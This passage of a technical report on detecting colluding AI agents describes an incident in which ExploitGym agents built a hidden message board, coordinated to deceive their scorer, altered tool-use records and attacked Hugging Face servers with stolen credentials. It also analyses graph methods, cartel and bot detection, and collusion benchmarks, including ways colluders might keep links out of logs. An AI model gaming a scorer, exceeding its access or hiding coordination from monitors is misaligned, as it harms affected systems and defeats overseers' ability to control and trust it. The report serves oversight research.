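The traces also helped distinguish copying from independent invention. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder as its personal mailbox and announced it on the board. About five hours later, another agent created its own mailbox. The investigators believe the second agent had the idea independently, since in its reasoning it treated the mailbox as a new convention, which it introduced because the main listing had become too long. A method that uses only timing, such as NetInf, would still count this sequence as evidence for a link from the first agent to the second. The earliest clear case of copying the investigators found came about eight hours after the second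 mailbox, when another mailbox appeared and, within minutes, an agent inspected it and decided to make one too.

### Checking the records against each other

With both the board and the traces, the investigators could measure how complete the traces were. They drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the traces for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for another six. (The detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so it seems to count one message twice.)

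Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the traces recorded a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because many traces ended early or lost a stretch when the agent's computer reverted to an earlier state, which also erased the agent's memory of that stretch. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that later noticed messages it didn't remember sending.

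A sample of 100 messages supports slightly weaker claims. If 99 have a known author, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 95% to nearly 100%. For the 93 exact matches, the interval is 86% to 97%.

Any overseer with two separate records of the same exchanges can do this check, but it measures the share of messages covered, not the share of agents. Suppose the dataset lacked 50 agents that had each posted one message. Those 50 messages would be less than 0.1% of the total, and a random sample of 100 messages would have about an 8% chance of including any of them. Tracing can therefore confirm that an overseer's data includes the busy agents without revealing that many quiet ones are missing.

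### What the first selection missed

Before they had 1,300 traces, the investigators worked with about 285 on their first two visits. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or the vulnerabilities that the agents used. This selection missed most of the attack. The investigators looked for the agents that wrote 15 messages about the attack and found three of them in the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly for the same 15 and found six. It then tried to trace about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, succeeded with 25% of them, and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

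The results for the 15 messages also show that completeness estimates depend on how thorough the search is. A less thorough search gave an estimate of 20% instead of 40%. An overseer who can't find a message's author therefore shouldn't assume that the author's trace is missing.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and took every ExploitGym trace from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. This gave 1,196 traces, some of which were already in the first set. The rule selected agents for using the board, regardless of their purpose.

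With the fuller set, which included nearly all the traces, Wijk and colleagues corrected a basic mistake about the nodes. They had taken "PHASEONE", which appeared often on the board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name and usually referred to one of the most important coordinators. They had also been unsure whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent. They could now follow almost any message to its author, and found that names were usually consistent.

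The group's purpose also became clearer. After the second visit, the investigators still didn't know how sophisticated the coordination was. The fuller set of traces let them assign messages to projects and follow each project over several days. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity went into three ways of deceiving the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work. Traces selected for signs of intrusion would make the attack look like the group's original purpose.

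### How far one coordinator's orders reached

The agent that started the board had little budget left by 9 July, so it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task. The newer agent named itself PHASEONE followed by a number that OpenAI redacted. It sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work.

To estimate how many agents the coordinator's orders reached, the investigators picked 30 agents at random and traced their assignments back. Nine (30%) had received at least one assignment that began with the coordinator. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 48%, or about 200 to 570 of the 1,200 agents. This interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in tracing. A missed message anywhere in a chain would hide the coordinator's role, and a wrong match could make it appear involved when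 it wasn't. Receiving an assignment also doesn't prove that an agent carried it out.

This coordinator sent some assignments related to the attack on Hugging Face but didn't lead it. Other agents took over that role on 11 July, and the coordinator's share of assignments fell to about 5%. An overseer who ranked agents by their activity over the whole period could therefore have targeted the wrong agents when trying to stop the attack.

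It isn't clear that stopping the attack's main coordinators would have worked. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the 11 most important ones, all of which had stopped running by early on 12 July. Activity then fell sharply, but a large fraction of the other agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, so the drop doesn't show how much losing the coordinators mattered.

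It is similarly hard to explain why so many agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% took part. Participation rose quickly from about 20% once an agent had confirmed a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, which suggests that news on the board drew the others in. However, these agents already had much in common. Nearly all ran on the same model, and many shared the same false belief about the scorer. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had solved. Agents with these tasks were therefore more likely both to find the board and to want what the attack might provide, which is again the problem of homophily.

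The investigation covered only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison with agents that had equally hopeless tasks but never found it. In 100 traces from the peak hour of joining, an AI analyst found that 97 agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 25 had a direct assignment or were dividing up work. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The best evidence of influence is that agents used stolen credentials and attack methods that others had posted. It is very unlikely that hundreds of agents would have come up with the same ones independently.

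### Errors that remained

The agents also communicated outside the main board. They wrote in other parts of Artifactory, attached notes to stored items, and requested web pages with invented names so that Artifactory would save the names. They exchanged some files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unapproved communication that went through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues consider this plausible but didn't investigate it carefully.

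Even a small channel can change which agent appears to have originated an idea. Within an hour of the main board's first message, an agent posted that others could probably calculate the secret codes they had to submit as proof of success. An older board, active about five hours before the main one, contains a very similarly worded message. Nobody knows when that message was posted, but if it came first, a graph of the main board may credit the wrong agent with one of the group's most useful ideas.

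Messages addressed to a particular agent were also hard to count. The investigators identified 24,778 but suspect the true number is much higher. Their published rule counts a message only if it opens with a word such as "ANSWER" or "ACK" and then contains "TO" or "FROM", so it would miss a message that opens with "ASSIGN", even one that names its recipient. A graph built from this count would leave out many of the orders an overseer needs to identify a coordinator.

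Agents could post under each other's names. On 13 July one agent did so by accident and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 of them had signed 429 messages, under 1% of the messages on the board. Identifying a message's author therefore usually means checking the trace or trusting the name on the message.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they spent about $400,000 worth of free computing credits on GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these analysis agents left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of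 view of the agents they were reading about, and once failed to make clear that an action was malicious.

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They noticed no case of this, but they weren't confident they would have. Having people check a random sample of the model's links would be safer than running it again, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

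### How OpenAI's account compares

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The investigators hadn't seen it beforehand, so its timeline is a useful check on the reconstructed times. All times in the table are UTC.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main board begins, 8 July | about 23:00 | 16:01 |
| Agent finds Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | about 09:40, two credentials | 09:41, 14 credentials |
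| Hugging Face server first reveals its data, 11 July | about 04:40 | 04:38 |
| Agent first runs commands on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | about 16:00 | 16:07 |

The last three times agree within minutes, but the investigators took some technical details of the attack from OpenAI and Hugging Face, so the agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

The seven-hour difference in the first row probably arises because the two accounts treat different events as the start of the board. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the board discovered that it could create folders, and about seven hours later it used one to ask for help. OpenAI's 16:01 entry is consistent with one of the agent's early test folders. If so, OpenAI dated the board from the first write and the investigators from the first message to another agent. The difference in the number of credentials is harder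 to explain.

The two reports also give different impressions of how trustworthy the traces are. The investigators found altered records of tool use in at least 96 traces, while OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

OpenAI's timeline also shows that evidence of contact was available before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board. They advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the board's existence or significance at the time. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. These agents were meant to have no contact, so a single confirmed link should have been enough to prompt an investigation,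 even without a map of the whole group.

### Two crawls of Moltbook

Researchers who study Moltbook have no traces to check their graphs against. They use a crawler to collect whatever the site makes public. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) presents a dataset built this way for detecting coordinated agents. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) analyses the site's first 12 days.

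| | Mukherjee and colleagues | Price and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 28 January to 26 February | 28 January to 8 February |
| Active agents | 11,874 | 15,083 |
| Posts | 57,465 | 20,040 |
| Comments | 101,500 | 192,410 |
| Replies to comments | included | not included |

The first crawl covered the longer period, which contains the shorter one, so it should have found at least as many comments and agents as the second. Instead it found about half as many comments and over 3,000 fewer agents, so it missed at least 90,000 public comments. The second crawl also had gaps. The site returned at most 100 comments per post, so the most popular posts lost the most links, and it returned none for 1,006 posts that supposedly had some. Both crawls miss agents that only read. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, about 100 times the number of accounts that Price and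 colleagues saw post or comment.

The definition of a link matters even more than the gaps. Price and colleagues built two graphs from the same crawl. The first links two agents if they posted in the same community. It has about 32 million links, which join 62% of all possible pairs, mainly because so many agents posted in one general community. The second links each agent to the author of any post it commented on. If direction is ignored, these links join about 0.1% of pairs.

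The researchers gave less weight to links from large communities so that the general community would not dominate the first graph. If $k$ agents posted in a community, each pair gets a weight of $1/(k-1)$ for it. Sharing a community of five agents adds 0.25 to a link, while sharing one of 5,000 adds 0.0002. When the researchers removed every community with more than 100 members, 804 agents remained, in 99 tightly knit groups that the full graph had obscured.

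In the comment graph, only about 1% of links went in both directions, which Price and colleagues read as a sign that agents broadcast to each other more than they converse. The figure is a poor guide to how often agents answer each other, because their crawl didn't record replies to comments. If B answers A's comment under B's own post, the graph shows only A→B. The other crawl did record replies, and in it one pair of agents answered each other 137 and 123 times.

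Neither graph would be easy to turn into an influence graph. Transfer entropy can need about a thousand steps, but 46% of the accounts that Price and colleagues observed posted or commented exactly once, and only 7% did so more than 20 times.

### Labelling coordination without knowing the truth

Mukherjee and colleagues define a coordination episode as at least five agents engaging with the same post or comment within ten minutes. They then link every pair of agents in the episode, so nine agents produce 36 links. This definition captures both agents that act together and agents that happen to be reading the same popular post. The researchers acknowledge this and say coordination need not be malicious.

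The dataset's labels for suspicious coordination are based on the site's spam flags. A post or comment gets a positive label if the site marked it as spam and a burst of agents engaged with it. An agent gets a positive label if it repeatedly takes part in such bursts. Nobody checked these labels by hand, and agents without a positive label may still have colluded. A detector trained on the dataset could learn to predict the site's moderation decisions, but its precision and recall for real collusion would remain unknown.

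The dataset's best-known result is that posts with a coordination episode received 506% more engagement in their first five days than similar posts without one, or about six times as much. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because an episode requires at least five agents to engage with a post within ten minutes, and those actions presumably count towards the post's engagement. The researchers matched posts by community and time of creation, but a more interesting post would attract both an early burst of activity and more comments later.

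They also report that coordinated posts appeared 243% more often in snapshots of the site's feeds. They count 5,479 coordinated posts and say that 87% of them appeared in at least one snapshot. That would take almost 4,800 sightings, but the snapshots contain only 3,100 sightings of posts in total. The exposure figure must therefore be based on a smaller set of posts than they suggest.

Changing the definition of an episode changes the results considerably. With minimums of three, five or seven agents and windows of five or ten minutes, the number of episodes ranged from 2,058 to 7,485. The engagement difference ranged from 352% to 506%, and the researchers' default setting gave the highest value.

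The site's own accounts had a larger effect. The dataset links 2,328 agents, about a fifth of the total, to the X account of Moltbook's creator, and the researchers explain that he made many agents for maintenance and testing. Removing the activity linked to the platform reduced the number of coordinated posts from 5,479 to 2,375 and the engagement difference to 365%. More than half of the apparent coordination therefore involved accounts with a known shared cause. Some ownership records may also be wrong, since they assign the ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion to the same person.

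Upvotes, which would help in studying coordination, are probably missing too. The dataset is designed to link each agent to everything it upvoted. But it has 158,924 engagement links, almost exactly the number of posts and comments combined (158,965), which leaves none for upvotes. Price and colleagues found that the site shows only how many votes a post received, not who cast them. A group that coordinated only by upvoting would not appear in either graph.

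Some descriptions of influence are also stronger than the data support. Mukherjee and colleagues say a comment triggers activity when another agent comments on the same post afterwards. In one community, several agents' comments were followed in this way nearly every time. But that community had 4,332 comments on only 11 posts, so almost any comment would have been followed by another. Many of these supposed triggers never received a direct reply.

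Some of the Moltbook accounts may not be agents. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report suggesting that the site had little or no way to check whether a person or an AI model ran an account. They therefore make no claims about who was behind a post or what the poster intended. Their graph contains a close cluster of 14 accounts that all promote one cryptocurrency. These could be 14 agents working together, or one person running 14 accounts. An overseer would need the operators' records or the agents' traces to tell which.

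## Finding a colluding group in an uncertain graph

The 14 Moltbook accounts that promoted one cryptocurrency stood out because they formed a close cluster. An overseer can search any interaction graph for such clusters, on the theory that colluding agents need to coordinate and so have more links with each other than with everyone else. The search's success depends mostly on how many of the group's links were recorded and whether the overseer already suspects anyone.

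### A dense group in a random graph

The usual mathematical model links each pair of $N$ agents at random with probability $q$, but links pairs inside a small group of about $K$ agents with a higher probability $p$. *Computational Lower Bounds for Community Detection on Random Graphs* (2014) calls the problem of telling whether a graph contains such a group "planted dense subgraph detection".

Suppose ten of 1,000 agents collude. Links connect 60% of the pairs within the group and 2% of all other pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so the colluders have about 27 links with each other, while ten agents chosen at random would have about one.

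Counting links doesn't reveal the colluding group. The whole graph has about 10,000 links, give or take about 100 by chance, and the colluders add only 26. A colluder has about 25 contacts and an ordinary agent about 20, but roughly 150 ordinary agents also have 25 or more.

A scan statistic looks at groups instead. The overseer counts the links $e(C)$ inside every possible group $C$ of ten agents and takes the largest count:

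$$S=\max_{|C|=10}e(C).$$

There are $2.6\times10^{23}$ possible groups, so some will have many links by luck. If nobody colludes, the expected number of groups with at least $m$ links is

$$E(m)=\binom{1000}{10}\sum_{j=m}^{45}\binom{45}{j}q^j(1-q)^{45-j}.$$

For $m=27$ and $q=0.02$, the sum is about $1.6\times10^{-34}$ and $E$ is about $4\times10^{-11}$. If the overseer has complete records and finds ten agents with 27 links among them, chance is not a plausible explanation.

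In practice, the overseer won't know that the group has ten members. The monitor in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, for example, has to allow for any number of colluders from one to all but one. Scanning 50 different group sizes makes a false match more likely, but an overseer can easily tolerate that when the expected number of false matches is so small.

### What missing links do to the search

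The margin disappears quickly when records are incomplete. The table assumes that links go missing at random and at the same rate inside and outside the group.

| Links on record | Links seen among the colluders | Innocent groups of ten expected to have as many | Chance that one particular innocent group has as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27 | $4\times10^{-11}$ | $2\times10^{-34}$ |
| 80% | 22 | 0.0002 | $9\times10^{-28}$ |
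| 70% | 19 | 3 | $1\times10^{-23}$ |
| 50% | 14 | 3 million | $1\times10^{-17}$ |
| 30% | 8 | 80 trillion | $3\times10^{-10}$ |
| 10% | 3 | $3\times10^{19}$ | 0.0001 |

When 70% of links are on record, the colluders are already one of several equally suspicious groups, and at 30% they are one of 80 trillion. The number is so large because about a quarter of all agents still have at least eight visible contacts at 30%. Any of these agents, together with eight of its contacts and one other agent, forms a group of ten with at least eight visible links.

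The last column applies when the overseer already suspected ten specific agents before looking at the graph. The overseer then tests one group instead of $2.6\times10^{23}$, and the chance of eight links among ten innocent agents would be about 3 in 10 billion. Even if only five of the colluders' links were recorded, the chance of that many among innocent agents would be about 1 in 130,000, so partial records can confirm a prior suspicion even when they are too incomplete to identify the group without one.

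The likelihood ratio gives the same result in another form. If 30% of links are on record, the link rates become 18% inside a colluding group and 0.6% elsewhere, and eight visible links are

$$\left(\frac{0.18}{0.006}\right)^{8}\left(\frac{0.82}{0.994}\right)^{37}\approx 530\text{ million}$$

times as likely if the ten agents collude. An overseer who gave this group a 1 in 1,000 chance of colluding beforehand should now be nearly certain. If the overseer had no suspects and found the group by searching, it started with odds of about 1 in $10^{23}$, and a factor of 530 million is nowhere near enough.

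The list of suspects doesn't have to be complete. If the overseer can name seven of the ten colluders and searches for the other three, there are about 163 million ways to complete the group, and on average only about 0.05 of these groups would have eight links by chance. If it can name only five, an average of about 2,400 groups would. Wrong names are a bigger problem than missing ones. A list of five colluders and five innocent agents would have about two visible links, and 3% of entirely innocent groups of ten have at least that many.

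The suspicion also has to come from somewhere other than the graph. An overseer who notices a cluster in the graph and then tests whether its members have unusually many links has in effect searched all the groups, so the last column of the table doesn't apply. A tip from another agent or odd prices would be a valid starting point. An earlier month of records would also be valid if the two months' errors are independent.

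The analysis so far assumes that the colluders' links go missing as often as everyone else's. Suppose instead that the colluders keep 95% of their links out of the log and every other link is recorded. The visible link rate is then 3% inside the group and 2% elsewhere. On average, the ten colluders have 1.35 visible links among themselves, compared with 0.9 for ten innocent agents. At least one link appears in 75% of colluding groups and 60% of innocent ones, so even a correct list of suspects is hard to distinguish from a list of innocent agents.

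A low count caused by a software error would look the same. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analyses a wiki that AI agents used to work together without approval, and reports that "every unexplained zero in this paper turned out to be a bug". Before clearing a group because it has no visible links, an overseer should check that the software can find known links.

### Groups that aren't dense

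Ten colluders can work with nine links instead of 27, arranged in a star, if one coordinator gives orders to nine agents that never contact each other. In the full graph of 1,000 agents, the average agent has 20 contacts, so almost any agent and nine of its contacts look the same as a coordinator and its followers.

The shape matters even more when someone can tamper with the rest of the graph. *Robust Detection of Planted Subgraphs in Semi-Random Models* (2025) considers an adversary who may remove links outside the hidden group before the overseer sees the graph. This can destroy clues such as an unusual total number of links. Whether detection is possible then depends on the density, measured in links per member, of the group's densest part. A star has just under one link per member however large it grows, and no part of it is denser than the whole, while the ten colluders in the main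 example have 2.7 links per member.

Scan statistics can also use information about the agents themselves. Suppose the overseer has a suspicion score for every agent, and each of the ten colluders scores one standard deviation above normal. None of them looks unusual alone, but if the scores are independent, their average is 3.2 standard errors above normal. The overseer can use the contact graph to decide which agents to average together. *Changepoint Detection over Graphs with the Spectral Scan Statistic* (2012) gives a faster approximation to the natural test, which checks every well-connected cluster for unusual activity. The approximation is close to optimal on balanced binary trees, which resemble a chain of command where each agent directs two others.

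*Near-optimal Anomaly Detection in Graphs using Lovász Extended Scan Statistic* (Sharpnack, Krishnamurthy and Singh, 2013) also replaces an exact test that takes too long to compute. The replacement comes close to known limits on detection for grids and for graphs that join each point to its nearest neighbours. An agent network with a few busy planners looks like neither, so an overseer would have to check how well the method works on such a network.

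### What a computer can find

A computer checking a billion groups a second would need about 8 million years to scan every group of ten among 1,000 agents. Theorists have mainly used the planted clique problem to study whether faster methods exist. The task is to find a clique, a group in which every pair is linked, hidden in a graph where half of all other pairs are linked at random.

Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, explains that the largest clique that arises by chance among $N$ agents has about $2\log_2N$ members. An exhaustive search can therefore find a hidden clique somewhat larger than that. Known fast algorithms, meaning those whose running time is polynomial in $N$, need a clique of about $\sqrt N$ members. The gap between these thresholds is small for 1,000 agents (about 20 and 32 members) but large for a million (about 40 and 1,000).

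Fast algorithms can find cliques somewhat smaller than $\sqrt N$ if they are allowed more time. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, find cliques of about $0.33\sqrt N$ members in roughly $N^{2.37}$ steps. For a million agents, finding a clique of 332 would take about $10^{14}$ steps, which is feasible. By their figures, a clique of 76 would take an infeasible $10^{25}$ steps or so.

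Nobody has proved that the gap is unavoidable. The best evidence is that several families of algorithms provably fail below $\sqrt N$. One of these families, which Wein surveys, computes low-degree polynomials from the link data, for example by counting triangles. Another argument that cliques are hard to find relied on the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The hypothesis implied that an algorithm for finding a clique of $k$ members in an arbitrary graph could not do much better than trying every group of that size, but OpenAI published a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false.

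That doesn't make its consequences false, as computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). In December, he wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that nobody knows a way to find 300 mutual friends on Facebook that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Cryptographers also still trust that the planted clique problem is hard. In November, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues built an encryption scheme whose security depends partly on that hardness, in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026).

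*Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) proves that, in its model, a hidden group can be detectable by exhaustive search but not by any fast algorithm only if the group's density grows as some power of the population size. A star doesn't meet that condition, so a fast algorithm can detect any star that an exhaustive search can.

The ten colluders are also easier to find than one would expect from the number of groups, because agent graphs have far fewer links than the graphs in the clique problem. Two colluders with a link share about 3.3 contacts on average, mostly other colluders, compared with 0.4 for two ordinary agents. Using a laptop, the overseer could take seconds to remove every link between agents with fewer than four shared contacts. This would leave about 11 of the colluders' 27 links and only about eight of the other 10,000. The 11 would connect the same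 few agents, while the eight would be scattered across the population.

The shortcut depends on complete records too. When 30% of links are recorded, two linked colluders have on average only 0.3 shared contacts that appear in the records. In a population of about a thousand agents with few links each, missing records are therefore a bigger obstacle than computing time. In much larger or denser populations, a fast search that finds no colluding group is weak evidence that none exists.

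### Cartels

Economists have tried a similar search on companies, and in one case they had a confession to check it against. In 1993, representatives of two Ohio dairies admitted rigging bids for school milk contracts around Cincinnati with a third firm, which later settled out of court.

Wachs and Kertész (2019), in *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets*, built a network of the milk suppliers for each of ten years, with stronger links between firms that more often bid for the same contracts. They used an algorithm to find small, possibly overlapping groups and scored each group on coherence and exclusivity. Coherence is the geometric mean of the group's link weights divided by their ordinary mean. It equals 1 if all the links are equally strong, and 0.57 if the links have weights of 1, 4 and 16. Exclusivity is the share of the members' total link weight that stays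 inside the group, which would be about 21% in the example of ten colluders among 1,000 agents.

The algorithm found the cartel as a group in every year, with high scores on both measures. Wachs and Kertész describe the false-positive rate as low. This is a good result, but it comes from only one cartel, observed ten times, and the firms weren't trying to avoid this kind of analysis.

They then applied the method to nearly 150,000 public contracts in the Republic of Georgia from 2011 to 2016, with about 15,000 bidders. They called a group suspicious if both its scores were above the 80th percentile of groups in shuffled data, where firms bid at random on contracts for the same kind of product. If the two scores were independent, 4% of random groups would pass this test. The share could reach 20% if the same groups scored high on both.

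Georgia had no confirmed cartels in public procurement, so the researchers could only check whether the suspicious groups had the usual warning signs:

| Average for each type of group | Suspicious groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Price, as a share of the official maximum | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| Variation in prices, relative to the mean | 0.098 | 0.117 |
| Variation among bids for one contract, relative to the mean | 0.047 | 0.055 |
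| Share of groups in which a member protested another's win | 13% | 24% |

All four differences are statistically significant and in the expected direction, but they don't measure precision or recall. Some also have an innocent explanation, since a group that meets few outside bidders could charge more without any agreement. The lack of confirmed cartels doesn't rule out collusion. Wachs and Kertész cite an estimate that a working cartel has about a 10% chance of discovery in any year. At that rate, a cartel that operated for all six years would have a 53% chance of staying hidden.

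### Coordinated accounts on social media

On social media, the accounts in a coordinated campaign may never contact each other, so researchers look for shared behaviour. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) start with a guess about what coordination would look like, such as many accounts posting the same images. They list the traces each account left, such as the images it posted, link accounts whose traces are unusually similar, drop the weak links and look for clusters. One of their similarity measures, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of traces two accounts share by the total number of distinct traces the two left. If two accounts each posted ten different images and six were the same, the coefficient is 6/14, or about 0.43.

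Popular content creates false links, because thousands of unconnected people may share the same joke. Pacheco and colleagues suggest giving common traces less weight and keeping only the strongest links, which raises precision but lowers recall. They also leave out accounts with too little activity to judge, so they would miss a colluder that rarely posts. In their study of images from the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they excluded accounts that had tweeted fewer than five images.

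In another case, the researchers looked for Twitter accounts that took turns using the same username, and found clusters totaling 7,879 accounts. Other people had independently exposed two of the groups. In one, 23 accounts adopted the same username within five days. The researchers suspect the accounts were trying to keep a persona alive and avoid suspension after reports of abuse. Twitter had banned the username by the time of the study, but 21 of the 23 accounts were still active. In the other group, six accounts shared seven usernames, some supporting Donald Trump and some opposing him, and seemed to be raising money from both sides. Twitter later suspended all six.

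These detections are real, but nobody had a complete list of coordinated accounts, so the recall is unknown. The researchers suspected that the largest cluster, with 722 accounts, was running several campaigns for one group, but they left this for later study. They recommend inspecting every cluster by hand, because the method finds both harmful and harmless coordination. A later survey, *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), also covers a broad range, citing work on grassroots activism and protest as well as election interference.

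Pacheco and colleagues assume that ordinary users act somewhat independently, so they treat surprising similarity as suspicious. That assumption fails for copies of one AI model. In Anthropic's experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a code branch, and their method would have linked all 18 unless it treated the name as popular content. Stolen passwords and coined names would be better traces for linking agents.

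Sudden changes in a graph can also have innocent causes. *Anomaly Detection in Time Series of Graphs using Fusion of Graph Invariants* (2012) tests detectors that compare each week's email graph with those of earlier weeks, using data from 184 executives at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. The anomaly they were meant to find, in week 132, was caused by an employee changing email address. An agent that restarts under a new name could trigger the same alarm.

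### Teams that look like conspiracies

A dense group is often a legitimate team. Suppose the operator of the 1,000 agents also runs 20 approved teams of ten, and 60% of the pairs in each team have a link. A perfect scan of complete records would return 21 groups, one of which is colluding, so its precision would be about 5%. The formula for chance groups doesn't help, because the teams didn't form by chance. Both the teams and the colluding group are dense because agents who work together need to communicate.

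An overseer can remove some of these false alarms by comparing the graph with the operator's list of teams and tasks instead of a random graph. In the earlier example of 20 teams of 50, links between teams were about 80 times rarer than links within them, so several links among agents from unrelated teams would deserve attention. But if an approved team starts colluding, it may not need any new links, and the overseer then needs evidence about what passes between the agents or what they do.

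A lack of disagreement within a group is one clue to collusion. *GroupGuard* (2026), a defence for teams of language-model agents, labels each link as support, questioning or information, so a group whose members support but never question each other stands out. The Georgian firms in suspicious groups were similarly less likely to protest each other's contracts. The clue is weaker for agents that run on the same model, since they may agree because the shared model gives them similar answers.

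Another sign of collusion is behaviour that makes sense only if others are cooperating. Wachs and Kertész describe an earlier study of the Ohio dairies, which found that cartel members often bid lower prices for schools further away, although transport is a major cost of supplying milk. In the marketplace, D and E were instructed to compete. If E keeps a price that loses money unless D matches it, and does so before D has moved, E's instructions don't explain the price.

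The overseer can also test whether a message means more to its intended reader than to anyone else. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) proposes replacing the suspected partner with an outsider in the same role and comparing how strongly each acts on the wording of the speaker's messages. If the two agents share a secret code, the partner should respond to wording that the outsider ignores. The test targets private codes, so it would miss agents that openly agree on a price or that, like D and E, match prices on a public board. A monitor that reads the messages can catch the open agreements.

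GroupGuard also probes suspects with a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave, before it isolates them. In the marketplace, the overseer could put a false inspection timetable in the scratch folder. If E raised its prices on exactly the days the timetable showed as free of inspections, the overseer would know that E reads the folder and uses it to avoid inspections. It still wouldn't know whether F had meant to help E, or whether D was involved.

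In *Critical Mass*, Jenkins proposes to separate collusion from teamwork using only the statistics of the agents' behaviour, by extending measures of synergy like the ones Riedl used. Jenkins tests the idea in simulations, where colluders differ from teammates in whatever way the programmer chose. Success there is little evidence that the method would work on real agents, because real colluding groups and real teams may differ only in what their operator approved.

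## How collusion detectors perform on AI agents

Four studies from 2026 test collusion detectors that start from agents' actions, messages, or internal activations rather than an interaction graph. The researchers mostly tested groups of eight agents or fewer and chose the colluders themselves, so they could check whether the detectors were right, which nobody could do on Moltbook.

### Actions and messages

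*Colosseum*, first released in February 2026, measures collusion by what it costs the agents' shared task. In one of its three settings, six agents each claim a ticket from a list of software jobs. A formula scores every combination of choices, so an auditor can calculate what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. An agent's regret $\delta_i$ is the extra reward it could have had by switching to its best option while the others kept theirs. The coalition advantage is the gap in average regret between the other agents and the colluders $C$:

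$$A=\frac{1}{|N\setminus C|}\sum_{i\notin C}\delta_i-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\delta_i,$$

where $N$ is the whole group. If the two colluders each miss their best reward by 1 point and the other four agents miss theirs by 4, the advantage is 3. Separately, GPT-5.4 reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

In tests of 19 models, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel but did not tell them to collude. The average rating of the messages rose by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, but the average rise was not statistically significant, and if rises and falls were equally likely, at least 11 models would show a rise about a third of the time. The researchers then ran GPT-4.1 mini 50 times and found a significant gain, but they had picked that model because its gain already looked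 large. When they told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models.

Even the rise in the ratings may not reflect collusion. In one private message that the researchers give as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent discusses who should take which job and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" This could also be ordinary teamwork. One of the three rating scales also lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so a private channel could raise the rating by itself. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

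Other agents used their messages to plan collusion but then often chose innocent actions, a pattern the researchers call "collusion on paper". An overseer who read only the messages would overestimate the harm these agents did.

Measuring only the harm can also mislead. In a hospital setting, the researchers told some colluders to benefit themselves without lowering the shared reward. When the colluders included the agent that controlled the supplies, they usually did better than the other agents, yet the hospital's overall regret stayed at the level of honest runs. The coalition advantage can reveal this only if the overseer already knows who the colluders are. An overseer who doesn't know could calculate it for all 15 pairs of six agents, but some pair will nearly always do better than the others by chance. *Colosseum* doesn't report how often such a search would flag an innocent pair.

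### Probes on activations

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, April 2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark for detectors that use activations. In its basic scenarios, called Core, a committee of four agents discusses a case for three rounds and then votes. In the collusion runs, two agents have secret instructions to push the worse option and can communicate over a private channel that the monitor can't see.

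A probe trained on these runs scores how much each agent's activations resemble a colluder's, and the monitor combines the four scores into one. One method, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score. Another, Deception Split, subtracts the average of the lower two from the average of the top two. If the agents score 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4, Peak Suspicion gives 2.1 and Deception Split gives 2.0. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the probe.

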